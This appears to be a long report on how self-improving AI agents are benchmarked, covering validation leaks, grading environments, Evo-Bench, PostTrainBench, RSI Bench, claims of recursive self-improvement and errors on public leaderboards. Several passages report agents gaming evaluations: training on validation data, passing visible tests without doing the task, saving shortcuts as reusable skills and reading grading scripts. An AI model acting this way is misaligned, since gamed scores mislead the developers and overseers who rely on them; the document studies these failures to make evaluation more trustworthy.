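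Their validation sets each had at least 5,000 examples. They calculate how far a validation score could be from the true one when feedback is restricted in this way. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 submissions, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. For a benchmark with 100 tasks, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points. The reassuring results on large datasets are therefore weak evidence that a small agent benchmark can stay reliable under the same repeated submissions.

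Access to the validation examples themselves was much more damaging. Bertran and colleagues gave agents this access and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agent had used validation examples for training.

To detect this, they described each strategy in at most 128 tokens to a fresh agent that had no validation data. The fresh agent reproduced none of the 38 inflated results and all but six of the other 64. This check is useful for general methods, such as ways of training a model or verifying a bug fix. It works less well for a memory full of facts, because the quirks of a large database won't fit into 128 tokens even if the agent learned them legitimately.

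### Leaks and how they show in the logs

Careful statistics can't protect a benchmark if the answers reach the agent some other way. The table lists four common leaks.

| Leak | What to look for in the logs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the model's training data | Correct details that the agent hasn't looked up yet | Change the names and values, or write new tasks |
| Answers on the web | Searches for the benchmark's name or for whole sentences from a task | Block the network or supply a fixed set of pages |
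| Feedback that reveals a later answer | An answer that matches earlier feedback, with no work in between | Search the feedback for later answers before the run |
| Notes that store solutions | The agent opens a note and copies its answer | Repeat the task with different values |

Answers in the training data usually raise both the stateless and stateful scores, which inflates an agent's reward but tends to shrink its measured gain. Bertran and colleagues reduced the risk of such leaks by making the agent train models from scratch on tasks such as ImageNet, where a pretrained model might already have seen the validation images. They acknowledge that data from after the model's training would be a better safeguard. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests that developers could also use its tasks to train models. That may produce better agents, but the exam would no longer be a fair test of models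 trained on its tasks.

Web access can inflate the gain itself. An agent that finds a page of answers during its third task can save it for the rest of the stream, while the stateless agent has to find it again each time. The leak can also be part of a method's design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tests a harness-improvement system that normally searches outside sources for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. The researchers switched that search off so that any gain had to come from the system's own work.

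When the agent receives feedback, the evaluator has to distinguish leaked answers from the structure that questions in a stream are meant to share. For example, the agent can fairly learn from an error message that electronics prices are in cents and use this on later questions, but a message that prints the total sales for every category is a leak if a later question asks for one of those totals.

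Storing solutions is sometimes reasonable, just as an employee who gets the same question every Monday should keep the answer. It becomes a problem when the evaluator presents the resulting gain as evidence of a reusable method. "March refunds were $48,200" answers one question, while a note on where to find refunds and how to convert the units helps with any month. If the gain disappears when the evaluator changes the values but not the method, the agent had probably stored answers.

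### Scores that rise without the work being done

An agent can also raise its score by satisfying the grader without doing the task, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. Those tests cover only some of what the program should do, so passing them is limited evidence that it works.

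Benchmarks score the work with tests that the agent never sees. These tests lose their value if the agent can submit repeatedly and learn the result each time, because they then work like selection tasks.

A clean grading environment prevents the agent from affecting how its work is graded. The evaluator copies only the finished work to a fresh machine that has the original tests and grading software and that the agent can't access. Bertran and colleagues similarly protected validation data in their normal runs by keeping the examples out of the agent's workspace and letting it request only a result, so the restriction didn't depend on the agent following instructions. In Continual Learning Exam, the grading agent compares the submitted files and the final state of the applications with outcomes that the task authors specified in advance. The agent being tested can't pass just by reporting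 success, although the grading agent can still make mistakes.

Reviewers should also read the logs of successful runs, starting with those where the score jumped suddenly and then taking a random sample of the rest. A language model can help find suspicious cases, but a person should make the final decision under rules written before the run.

A self-improving agent can save a shortcut as a skill and reuse it, so reviewers should read the agent's notes, skills and code changes as well as its answers. If they reject a result from the middle of a stream, the later scores are suspect too. The evaluator should restore the last copy of the agent saved before the shortcut, close the loophole and rerun the rest of the stream. The stateless baseline should also be rerun on any task that the fix affects.

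## Scoring agents that improve other agents and models

Most of the benchmarks described so far measure what an agent gains from its own experience. A developer may instead want to know whether an agent can do part of their job by improving a harness or a model. Two research systems from 2025 tried to improve their own code.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave a coding agent access to its own source code. In each round, the best version so far read the results of earlier versions, chose an improvement and wrote the next version. At first the agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, so it wrote itself better editing tools. Its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000.

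The version that scored 53% had the highest of 16 scores on the same 50 tasks. The two versions before it scored 44% and 27%, and the one after it scored 51%. The first four versions averaged 17.5% and the last seven averaged 45%, so the agent almost certainly improved, but probably by less than the headline gain. The agent improved little in a separate run on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model already did well.

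In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept every working version of their agent in an archive. Any archived version could produce the next, so a change that lowered the score at first could still lead to a better one. In 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

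The improved harness also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the search had not used, from 19% to 59.5%.

Before-and-after scores like these leave several questions open. The Darwin Gödel Machine's changes included making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation. Zhang and colleagues also started with a deliberately simple agent with only two tools, and turning a bare harness into an ordinary one is easier than improving a good one. These scores also can't show which models are good at improving harnesses, because a stronger model would also do better at the tasks themselves.

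### Evo-Bench: one model edits, another does the tasks

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to improve an agent from the ability to do the tasks by assigning them to different models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash does all the tasks, while the model under test only edits the harness around it, working inside a fixed harness of its own. Every run begins with the same minimal harness for DeepSeek, which has a tool for running commands and another for submitting an answer. Even a model that is strong at the tasks can therefore raise the score only by writing a harness that helps DeepSeek do them.

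The model under test has up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. It can see detailed results on 160 validation tasks, and the evaluators then score its last version on 448 held-out tasks. These come from two benchmarks of search, two of office work and one of general agent tasks. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Harness written by | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting harness) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
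| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human engineers (one harness per domain) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall score by 16.6 points and came within 1.2 points of the human-designed harnesses. But about 13 of those 16.6 points came from search, which counts for 40% of the overall score because the score weights the five source benchmarks equally. Search supplied at least three-quarters of the gain for each of the nine models, while no model gained more than 3.3 points in office work. The starting harness had no web-search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol added one, among other changes. Adding the tool was useful engineering, but it isn't much evidence that the model could improve a harness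 that already had the obvious tools.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max beat the human-designed harness on general tasks, but the difference is two of the 64 held-out tasks in that domain. The half-point gap between first and second place overall is no more reliable, since each model had only one run.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Huang and colleagues picked 12 of the harnesses that four models had written for a separate set of tasks, and ran them on 2,329 candidate tasks. For each task, they calculated how strongly the harnesses' scores correlated with their averages on the other tasks. They dropped the 397 tasks with no positive correlation and preferred those with the highest correlations. This makes differences between harnesses easier to see, but the gains are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary sample of the same work. The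 selection may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which wrote some of the 12 harnesses and took the top three places.

Held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks can't show whether a harness has adapted to those benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness routes tasks to different procedures, including separate ones for the two office benchmarks. These procedures work on new tasks of the same two kinds but might not help with an office task that resembles neither. *EvoCowork* (2026) checks for this with two final tests, one on unseen tasks that involve a single type of office file and one on tasks that combine several types. Improvements on single file types did not automatically carry over to the tasks that combined them.

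A harness that suits one model may not suit another. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GLM-5.2 doing the tasks, Qwen3.7-Max's harness raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but lowered the general score from 73.4 to 46.9.

### PostTrainBench: training a model instead of writing a harness

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents change a model's weights through post-training, which turns a base model that mainly continues text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. It has to find its own data and write its own training code. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations.

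The natural comparison is with the official assistant versions of the same models, which their developers trained with far more computing power. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official versions. These are averages in which each benchmark has the weight

1 / (official score − base score)

With these weights, the result converts exactly into the average share of the gap that the agent closed:

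(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 36%

More than a third of that came from function calling, where the agent closed 89% of the gap, compared with 9% in creative writing. The abstract of the conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives a higher best score of 27.9%.

The untrained models scored 18.1% when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so part of what the agents achieved was possible without training. A score on this scale can exceed 100% when an agent does better than the developer. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scored 67%. The agent was training for that one test while Google was training a general assistant, so the result doesn't show that the agent is better at post-training in general.

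A PostTrainBench score reflects the whole agent, not just its model, because the harness has a large effect. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness but 7.7% in OpenCode, barely above the base models.

### RSI Bench and the share of the gap closed

Scale AI released RSI Bench on 2 December 2026. It covers much more of AI development than the previous two benchmarks, with 45 tasks in ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures, making models run faster and building better evaluators. In the procedure Yi and Gosai (2026) describe in *Introducing RSI Bench*, the agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 H100-hours (the equivalent of one chip for 12 hours). It can run a validation script any number of times to check its progress. The evaluators then copy its submission to a clean environment and score it on a hidden test. Each model attempts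 every task three times, and all three attempts count towards its average.

A new task has to pass eight checks:

1. Reviewers confirm that the proposal leaves room for improvement and has a realistic budget.
2. Automated checks and a model examine the files.
3. A submission that changes nothing must come back as invalid.
4. The evaluators rerun the baseline to measure its average and its variation.
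5. Agents try to cheat the grader, and the evaluators fix whatever works.
6. Four frontier agents make three attempts each under the real budget.
7. A model reads the logs of these attempts for rule-breaking.
8. Two researchers confirm that the task is clear, is still hard for frontier models, and separates strong models from weak ones.

The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closed:

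gap closed = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed (74 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 71% of the gap to a perfect score. The formula is the same as for normalised gain, except that the baseline is somebody else's method instead of the agent without its experience. An agent whose version does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100, and an invalid submission gets zero.

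GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of the 13 models, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pre-training tasks, which concern the initial training of a model on large amounts of text.

These percentages are easy to misread as increases over the baseline. A Chinese news report on the launch, 凤凰网科技's *AI模型要实现自我改进？* (2026), describes GPT-6.2 Astra's result as a 29.7% increase over baseline performance. In the example above, the agent's version solves 573% more problems than the baseline and closes 71% of the gap.

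### When nobody can reach the best score

Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible score but acknowledge that the theoretical best "isn't always achievable". In pre-training, loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A model would reach zero only if it were certain of every next word and always right. This is impossible with ordinary text because, for example, nobody can know for sure which name will follow "My sister is called".

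Suppose an agent lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.8. The score depends heavily on what counts as the best possible loss:

| Best possible loss | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 40% |
| 2.7 | 67% |

The share of the gap that an improvement closes also depends on the units. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and has a minimum of 1. Measured in perplexity, the same improvement is a drop from 20.1 to 16.4, which closes 19% of the gap.

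If the pre-training tasks use loss with zero as the best score, an average of 6.2% could be a substantial achievement. It would mean reducing a loss of 3.0 to 2.81, for example. The scale doesn't affect how models rank on a single task, because they all have the same baseline and best score, but it makes comparisons between areas unreliable. Agents could be equally good in two areas and still score 40% where the best score is attainable and 6% where it isn't.

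One way to make a pre-training score meaningful is to measure how much computing power the agent's method saves. The evaluator trains models with the baseline method, using two, four and eight times the normal amount of computing power. If the baseline needs four times as much to reach the agent's loss, the agent's method has cut the computing power needed by a factor of four. The evaluator doesn't need to know the lowest possible loss.

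Another solution is to compare agents with people. Yi and Gosai report no scores for human researchers given the same 12 H100-hours, so it is unclear whether 6.2% is worse than an expert's result. OpenRSI plans to score agents against the human-designed method they start from in its OpenRSI Index, an early-stage project. Its sample pre-training task uses 18,432 H100-hours per run, about 1,500 times the limit in RSI Bench. That is closer to real pre-training, but few evaluators have enough compute to repeat it.

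### Has recursive self-improvement arrived?

Yi and Gosai conclude from their results that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They propose that an AI system would at least have to be proficient at the tasks in RSI Bench before it could improve the process that builds it. If today's agents lack a necessary ability, they can't yet improve themselves recursively, so the argument holds even if RSI Bench doesn't measure recursion directly.

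The failures they describe support this, even if nobody can say what a perfect score would be. Agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. An agent that gives up with hours of its budget left is a poor replacement for a researcher. The tasks are also small and well defined, and choosing what to work on is probably harder.

Yi and Gosai don't say what score would count as "proficient", and an average of 29.7% can't settle the question when the maximum may be unreachable. Scores are low partly because the last check in their task selection excludes tasks that frontier models already do well. Averaging all three attempts also gives a lower figure than keeping only the best. If three attempts score 40, 0 and −20, the average is 6.7, but a developer with a reliable validation test would use the version that scored 40.

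Small improvements could also add up. An agent that closed 6.2% of the remaining gap in every round would close 47% of the original gap in ten rounds. This is optimistic, because improvements usually get harder to find, but a benchmark with a single round can't rule it out. The result shows that current public models are unreliable at this work when they do it alone. It is weaker evidence about how close they are to sustaining a loop of improvement, especially since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points more than GPT-6 Astra (29.7% against 24.9%) and they were released within about a month of each other.

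Other measurements give a different impression partly because they test different things. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026 on OpenAI's own index of models' ability to contribute to AI research. As 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out, OpenAI hasn't published all the tasks or how it combines them, so that figure can't be compared with RSI Bench.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the public version. The estimate describes people working with AI, while RSI Bench tests agents working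 alone, so the two results don't conflict even if the estimate is right.

### Better agents and better improvers

A claim that an agent "improves itself" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It made an improvement | The new version beats the original on held-out tasks |
| It keeps improving | Later versions beat earlier ones and can still do the old tasks |
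| It gets better at improving | A later version produces larger gains than the original when both start with the same agent and budget |

Only the last is full recursive improvement. Evo-Bench, PostTrainBench and RSI Bench each score one finished product against one baseline, so even a perfect score would support only the first claim.

A rising score doesn't establish recursive improvement. A fixed program could raise an agent's score from 40 to 46, then 50, then 52, without the program itself changing. Shrinking gains don't rule out recursive improvement either, because the easy changes come first and a better improver may face harder problems.

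A direct test would give the first and latest versions of the improver the same new task, such as improving a customer-service agent that scores 40%. If the first version raises the score to 46% and the latest raises it to 50%, the latest is the better improver by four points, regardless of how well either version handles customer service itself. The evaluator should repeat this several times and on several target agents, and score the resulting agents on held-out tasks.

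The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment came close to this test. Zhang and colleagues ran a second search in which the original agent wrote every change, instead of letting improved agents write later ones. That search improved early but soon levelled off, and the full system finished ahead. This suggests that the improved agents had become better at improving code. However, the experiment compared two entire searches rather than two improvers starting from the same agent. The rules for choosing which version to modify were also fixed, so only part of the process could improve.

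Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at modifying itself. This is reasonable because modifying a harness is a coding task, but an agent could fix bugs well and still have poor ideas about what to change. Ren and colleagues describe a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, and the measure rates an agent by the success of its descendants.

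Evidence for repeated improvement is stronger. 虎嗅网 describes AIDE², a system that ran for eight days without human help and produced seven successive improvements, including gains on tasks it had not seen. Its developers did not show that later versions were better at making improvements. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has established improvement that reliably accelerates.

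### Do gains survive a second round?

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tests whether a method can improve the same agent twice. It compares three methods. GEPA rewrites only the prompt in this study. In Meta Harness, a coding agent edits the harness code. RELAI-VCL can change any part of the harness but rejects changes that make the agent fail tasks it could already do. All three authors work for RELAI.ai, the company behind RELAI-VCL.

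Each method first had 200 trial runs to improve an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The evaluators then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent on all 22, and gave the method another 200 runs to improve it on the full set. They tested every agent twice on each task. The table converts their percentages into numbers of successful attempts.

| Method | 12 tasks, after round 1 (of 24) | 22 tasks, after round 1 (of 44) | 22 tasks, after round 2 (of 44) |
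|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL's gains compounded, because only it both did well on the new tasks and improved again in the second round. That second improvement was two more successful attempts out of 44, which could easily be luck. GEPA gained eight in the same round, but it had done badly on the new tasks beforehand. It had probably overfitted, since its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included advice that named particular tasks from the first set. On the ten new tasks alone, Meta Harness appears to have succeeded 14 times after the first round and RELAI-VCL 13 times.

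Meta Harness's later decline could have been avoided by keeping the version it had before the second round, which had 30 successes. Every version it produced in that round did worse, yet the evaluators scored one of the new versions.

The second-round scores come from the same tasks the methods were working on, so they don't show how the agents would do on new tasks. RELAI-VCL's changes make the agent search for the scripts that check its work, including in the folder where tests are normally stored. This is sensible when a task provides those scripts for the agent to use, but if some tasks left the grading scripts readable by accident, the search would raise the score without making the agent better at the work.

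The experiment also doesn't test whether the first round helped the second. To test this, an evaluator could start from the original agent and give each method all 400 runs on the full set of 22 tasks. If the resulting agent did as well on held-out tasks as the one improved in two rounds, the method could keep adding improvements, but the early ones would not have made the later ones easier to find.

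## How scores on public leaderboards go wrong

Most readers see results like these as one row on a public leaderboard, which doesn't show how the score was calculated. A single row for Continual Learning Bench requires a lot of calculation, as the table shows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history on Database Exploration.

| Step | In this case | What can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The agent answers 40 questions, and the evaluators repeat this five times | The model version, harness settings, crashes and time limits |
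| Record | Software logs the queries, answers and costs | Missing, doubled or wrongly labelled entries |
| Grade | A correct answer earns 1 − *q*/15 and a wrong one earns 0 | Tasks that never reach the grader, or a new version of the grader |
| Combine | An average total of 15.01 becomes (15.01 − 5.53) / (40 − 5.53) = 27.5%, which goes into an average over six streams | Failed runs left out, or a different reference score or maximum |
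| Publish | The average reward is 22.3% in the paper and 19.6% on the leaderboard | Which systems and runs appear, and which error figures |

An error at any of these steps usually still produces a believable percentage, so the leaderboard looks normal. The last row of the table is an example.

### Two sets of scores for the same 12 systems

The June 2026 paper on Continual Learning Bench covers the same 12 systems as the public leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues did on 25 November. All 12 costs agree to the nearest ten cents, but the scores differ.

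| System | Reward, paper (%) | Reward, board (%) | Gain, paper (%) | Gain, board (%) | Rank, paper / board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 1 / 1 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 2 / 2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 3 / 3 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 4 / 5 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 5 / 4 |
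| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 6 / 7 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 7 / 8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 8 / 10 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 9 / 9 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 10 / 6 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 11 / 11 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | −7.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 12 / 12 |

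Most of the differences between the leaderboard and the paper are small. Three are large: the reward of Claude Opus 4.7, the reward of the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the gain of the notepad with GPT-5.4. In all three cases, the leaderboard's figure is outside the paper's 95% interval.

These differences affect the conclusions. With full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 12.1 points in the paper but by only 1.3 on the leaderboard. The leaderboard therefore barely supports Asawa's remark in the August talk that the Opus-class models did worse. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full history have almost the same gain in the paper, but Mem0 is 3.5 points ahead on the leaderboard. This counts against the paper's finding that full history works better than dedicated memory.

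Applying the formula for normalised reward to the paper's totals for each stream reproduces all 12 of its rewards, so the paper is internally consistent. The matching costs suggest that both sets of scores come from the same runs, since new runs would almost certainly have cost a different amount. The board's totals for Blind Spectrum Monitoring also match the paper's to three decimal places. The difference must therefore come from the scores in the other five streams or from how the evaluators combined them.

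Cohort Studies is the obvious stream to check first, because Claude Opus 4.7 and the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the only systems with negative totals in it in the paper, and it lowered their average rewards by 8.3 and 13.2 points. But rescaling that stream's totals can't explain all the differences between the paper and the leaderboard. ACE and full history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost equal totals in it (0.759 and 0.762), yet ACE's reward is higher on the leaderboard than in the paper and full history's is lower.

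It is not known why the two sets of scores differ, or which is the correction, if either is. The board has no changelog, and Asawa did not mention any revised scores in the talk. The figures were not changing during the autumn, since the board of Asawa and colleagues showed the same ones on 16 October. Snorkel AI, which hosts the board, announced on 25 November that it was starting a team to audit and fix flaws in open benchmarks.

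The board is also out of date. Its newest models are from spring 2026, and it has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or any Gemini 4 model, although all of these appear in the results for other benchmarks on the same page. It also has no open-weight models and no systems that train the model's weights, both of which Asawa listed in August as still to come. First place therefore means the best of 12 systems that the evaluators chose in the spring, and a company that claims to beat "the top of the leaderboard" may only have used a newer model.

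### What the error figures leave out

The leaderboard's overall ranking has no error figures. Its top four rewards are within 1.3 points of each other, but the paper's 95% intervals for the same systems extend 4.1 to 9.1 points on either side, so the order of those four is very weak evidence of which system is better.

The board's table for Blind Spectrum Monitoring does have error figures. The evaluators ran Codex only once there, so its total is the least certain in the table, but the board lists it as "32.828 ± 0.000", which makes it look the most precise. The paper correctly leaves this error blank. Five other systems have totals within about one point of Codex's, so a second run could easily have moved Codex several places.

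For the other systems, the figures after "±" match the paper's standard errors, although the board doesn't label them. With five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the score. The interval for Mem0's "33.794 ± 2.986" is therefore roughly 25.5 to 42.1, which includes eight of the other 11 totals.

<br>

Each system's error for gain is identical to its error for reward. This would be right only if the stateless score had no error of its own. Asawa and colleagues ran that baseline once per system and treated it as exact. If a stateless run varies as much as a stateful one, with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the gain is

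√(*s*²/5 + *s*²) = 1.10*s*

instead of the 0.45*s* that comes from the five stateful runs alone. The true error would then be about 2.4 times the published one. In the paper's results for Codebase Adaptation, Mem0 gained 2.98 ± 1.10, which looks like a clear improvement. With the larger error it would be 2.98 ± 2.69, which could easily be chance.

Blind Spectrum Monitoring is an exception. Its 12 stateless totals all lie between 19.759 and 19.762, which suggests that the stateless score varies very little here. The evaluators can't have used one baseline for every system, because rounding could explain a spread of at most 0.002, and the totals spread over 0.003.

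In other streams, the systems don't share a stateless baseline. In Database Exploration, where a fresh agent has to work out the tables for itself, the stateless totals range from 3.5 to 8.2. Even among systems that use GPT-5.4, they range from 3.5 to 6.0, so the errors in those baselines matter.

### Four faults that nobody could see in the scores

This sort of problem can affect long-established leaderboards as well as new benchmarks with small teams. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports four faults on two long-established boards whose maintainers publish their data and take care over it. One is HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which researchers built partly to make agent evaluations more reliable. The other is τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that appears as Tau2 in the *AgentStream* results. Liu recalculated the scores from the published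 logs without running any agents.

The largest fault affected a comparison of two harnesses on airline customer service. HAL's Generalist harness works on many benchmarks, while its Tool-Calling harness was written for the airline benchmark. On 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing data in the airline's database, Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points across nine models. A reader could reasonably have concluded that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its performance.

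The gap between Generalist's and Tool-Calling's scores came from how their conversations ended. The grader ran only if the agent transferred the customer to a human or the simulated customer sent a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit, so the grader didn't run and the software recorded a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the rest by the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

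Most of that rise came from tasks where the agent only has to read the database. The benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged on these tasks, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. The corrected comparison is fair, though, because Tool-Calling had always benefited from the same rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist still rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in each of the 23 newly passed conversations.

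HAL's cost column had a different fault, in that it counted some model responses twice. When one piece of software calls a model through another, both may log the same response, and HAL added up all the entries. This exactly doubled the recorded usage in 70 of 134 runs and left it correct in 46. One system appeared to cost $149.98 for 50 tasks when it had cost $74.99. Because only some systems' costs were inflated, the error also distorted comparisons between systems. Charts of gain against cost, like those for Continual Learning Bench, depend on accurate cost figures.

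The third fault was in the logs. The grader carries out the reference solution to find the correct final state of the database, and the software recorded the grader's steps as if the agent had taken them. These steps appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools, but its record contains the complete reference solution. This is a particular danger for self-improving agents, because an agent that studies these logs as past experience would see the answers.

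The fourth arose when evaluators scored saved conversations again with newer grading software:

- In banking, the maintainers had announced the update and its effect on scores. It reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons between systems and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- In the airline tasks, new criteria changed 77 of 800 results, some up and some down. Scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. The list of changes included the new criteria but no warning that old and new scores were not comparable.
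- In telecom, four files lost between 59 and 82 points. The software checked the agent's name to decide how to rebuild the test, didn't recognise a variant of that name, and left out tools that the agent had used. It still printed a score.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults in their data about five weeks after Liu reported them. They added warnings to the site but left the numbers unchanged. Liu also had to correct the first version of the audit, which had missed 73 conversations that the grader had scored. This small sample of leaderboards can't show how common such faults are, but the conditions that caused them are ordinary, such as a harness that ends its work in a way the benchmark's designers didn't expect.

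### One set of runs, several scores

The same results can produce different scores even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 and crashes on 20. Its score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the agent or the test server caused the crashes, but readers can't tell which rule was used if a leaderboard gives only the percentage.

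Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected the code of 50 popular projects for training and testing agents. None of them reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. The most common practice was to drop failed runs without any visible count. Other projects counted them as ordinary failures, and a few recorded them where a reader of the score wouldn't see them.

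They also found 37 cases in which two projects' rules give different results for the same or comparable evidence. In an older example, the language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with one group's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's, because the two groups worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently. That comparison involves more than scoring, since a different prompt can change what the model writes.

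Masters and colleagues also kept the saved outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rule. The largest difference was 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the success rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On the original τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the result doesn't depend on their ability. Two papers could therefore produce scores that shouldn't be compared, even if each reports its scoring rule honestly.

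### Entries too close to rank

Even a correctly calculated score may not justify an entry's rank. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of coding agents, has 500 software issues, and the two entries tied for first place each solved 396. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the published results for every issue to test whether the differences between the top 30 entries are larger than chance would produce.

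They used McNemar's test, which, like the coin-toss calculation in REUSE, counts only the issues that only one of the two agents solves. Neighbours in the top 30 typically had different results on 61 issues, of which one agent solved 31 and the other 30. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the split would have to be about 39 to 22, a lead of 17 issues or 3.4 points.

The test couldn't separate any of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries, or entries up to five places apart. An agent that rose from eighth place to first would have solved 14 more issues, a gain the test doesn't distinguish from chance.

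One reason is that the leading agents solve mostly the same issues. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, every agent in the top ten solved the same 285, and none solved another 51. Only the remaining 164, about a third of the total, can affect their order.

Liu and colleagues don't conclude that the top 30 entries are equally good, because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. Entries further apart could often be separated, and the top 30 fell into two or three groups, depending on how strictly they corrected for the number of comparisons. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 issues and entries with a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 pairs of neighbours could be separated. Rankings can therefore work when a benchmark is large and the entries differ enough. The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so the results don't show how well the benchmark would separate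 the models of late 2026.

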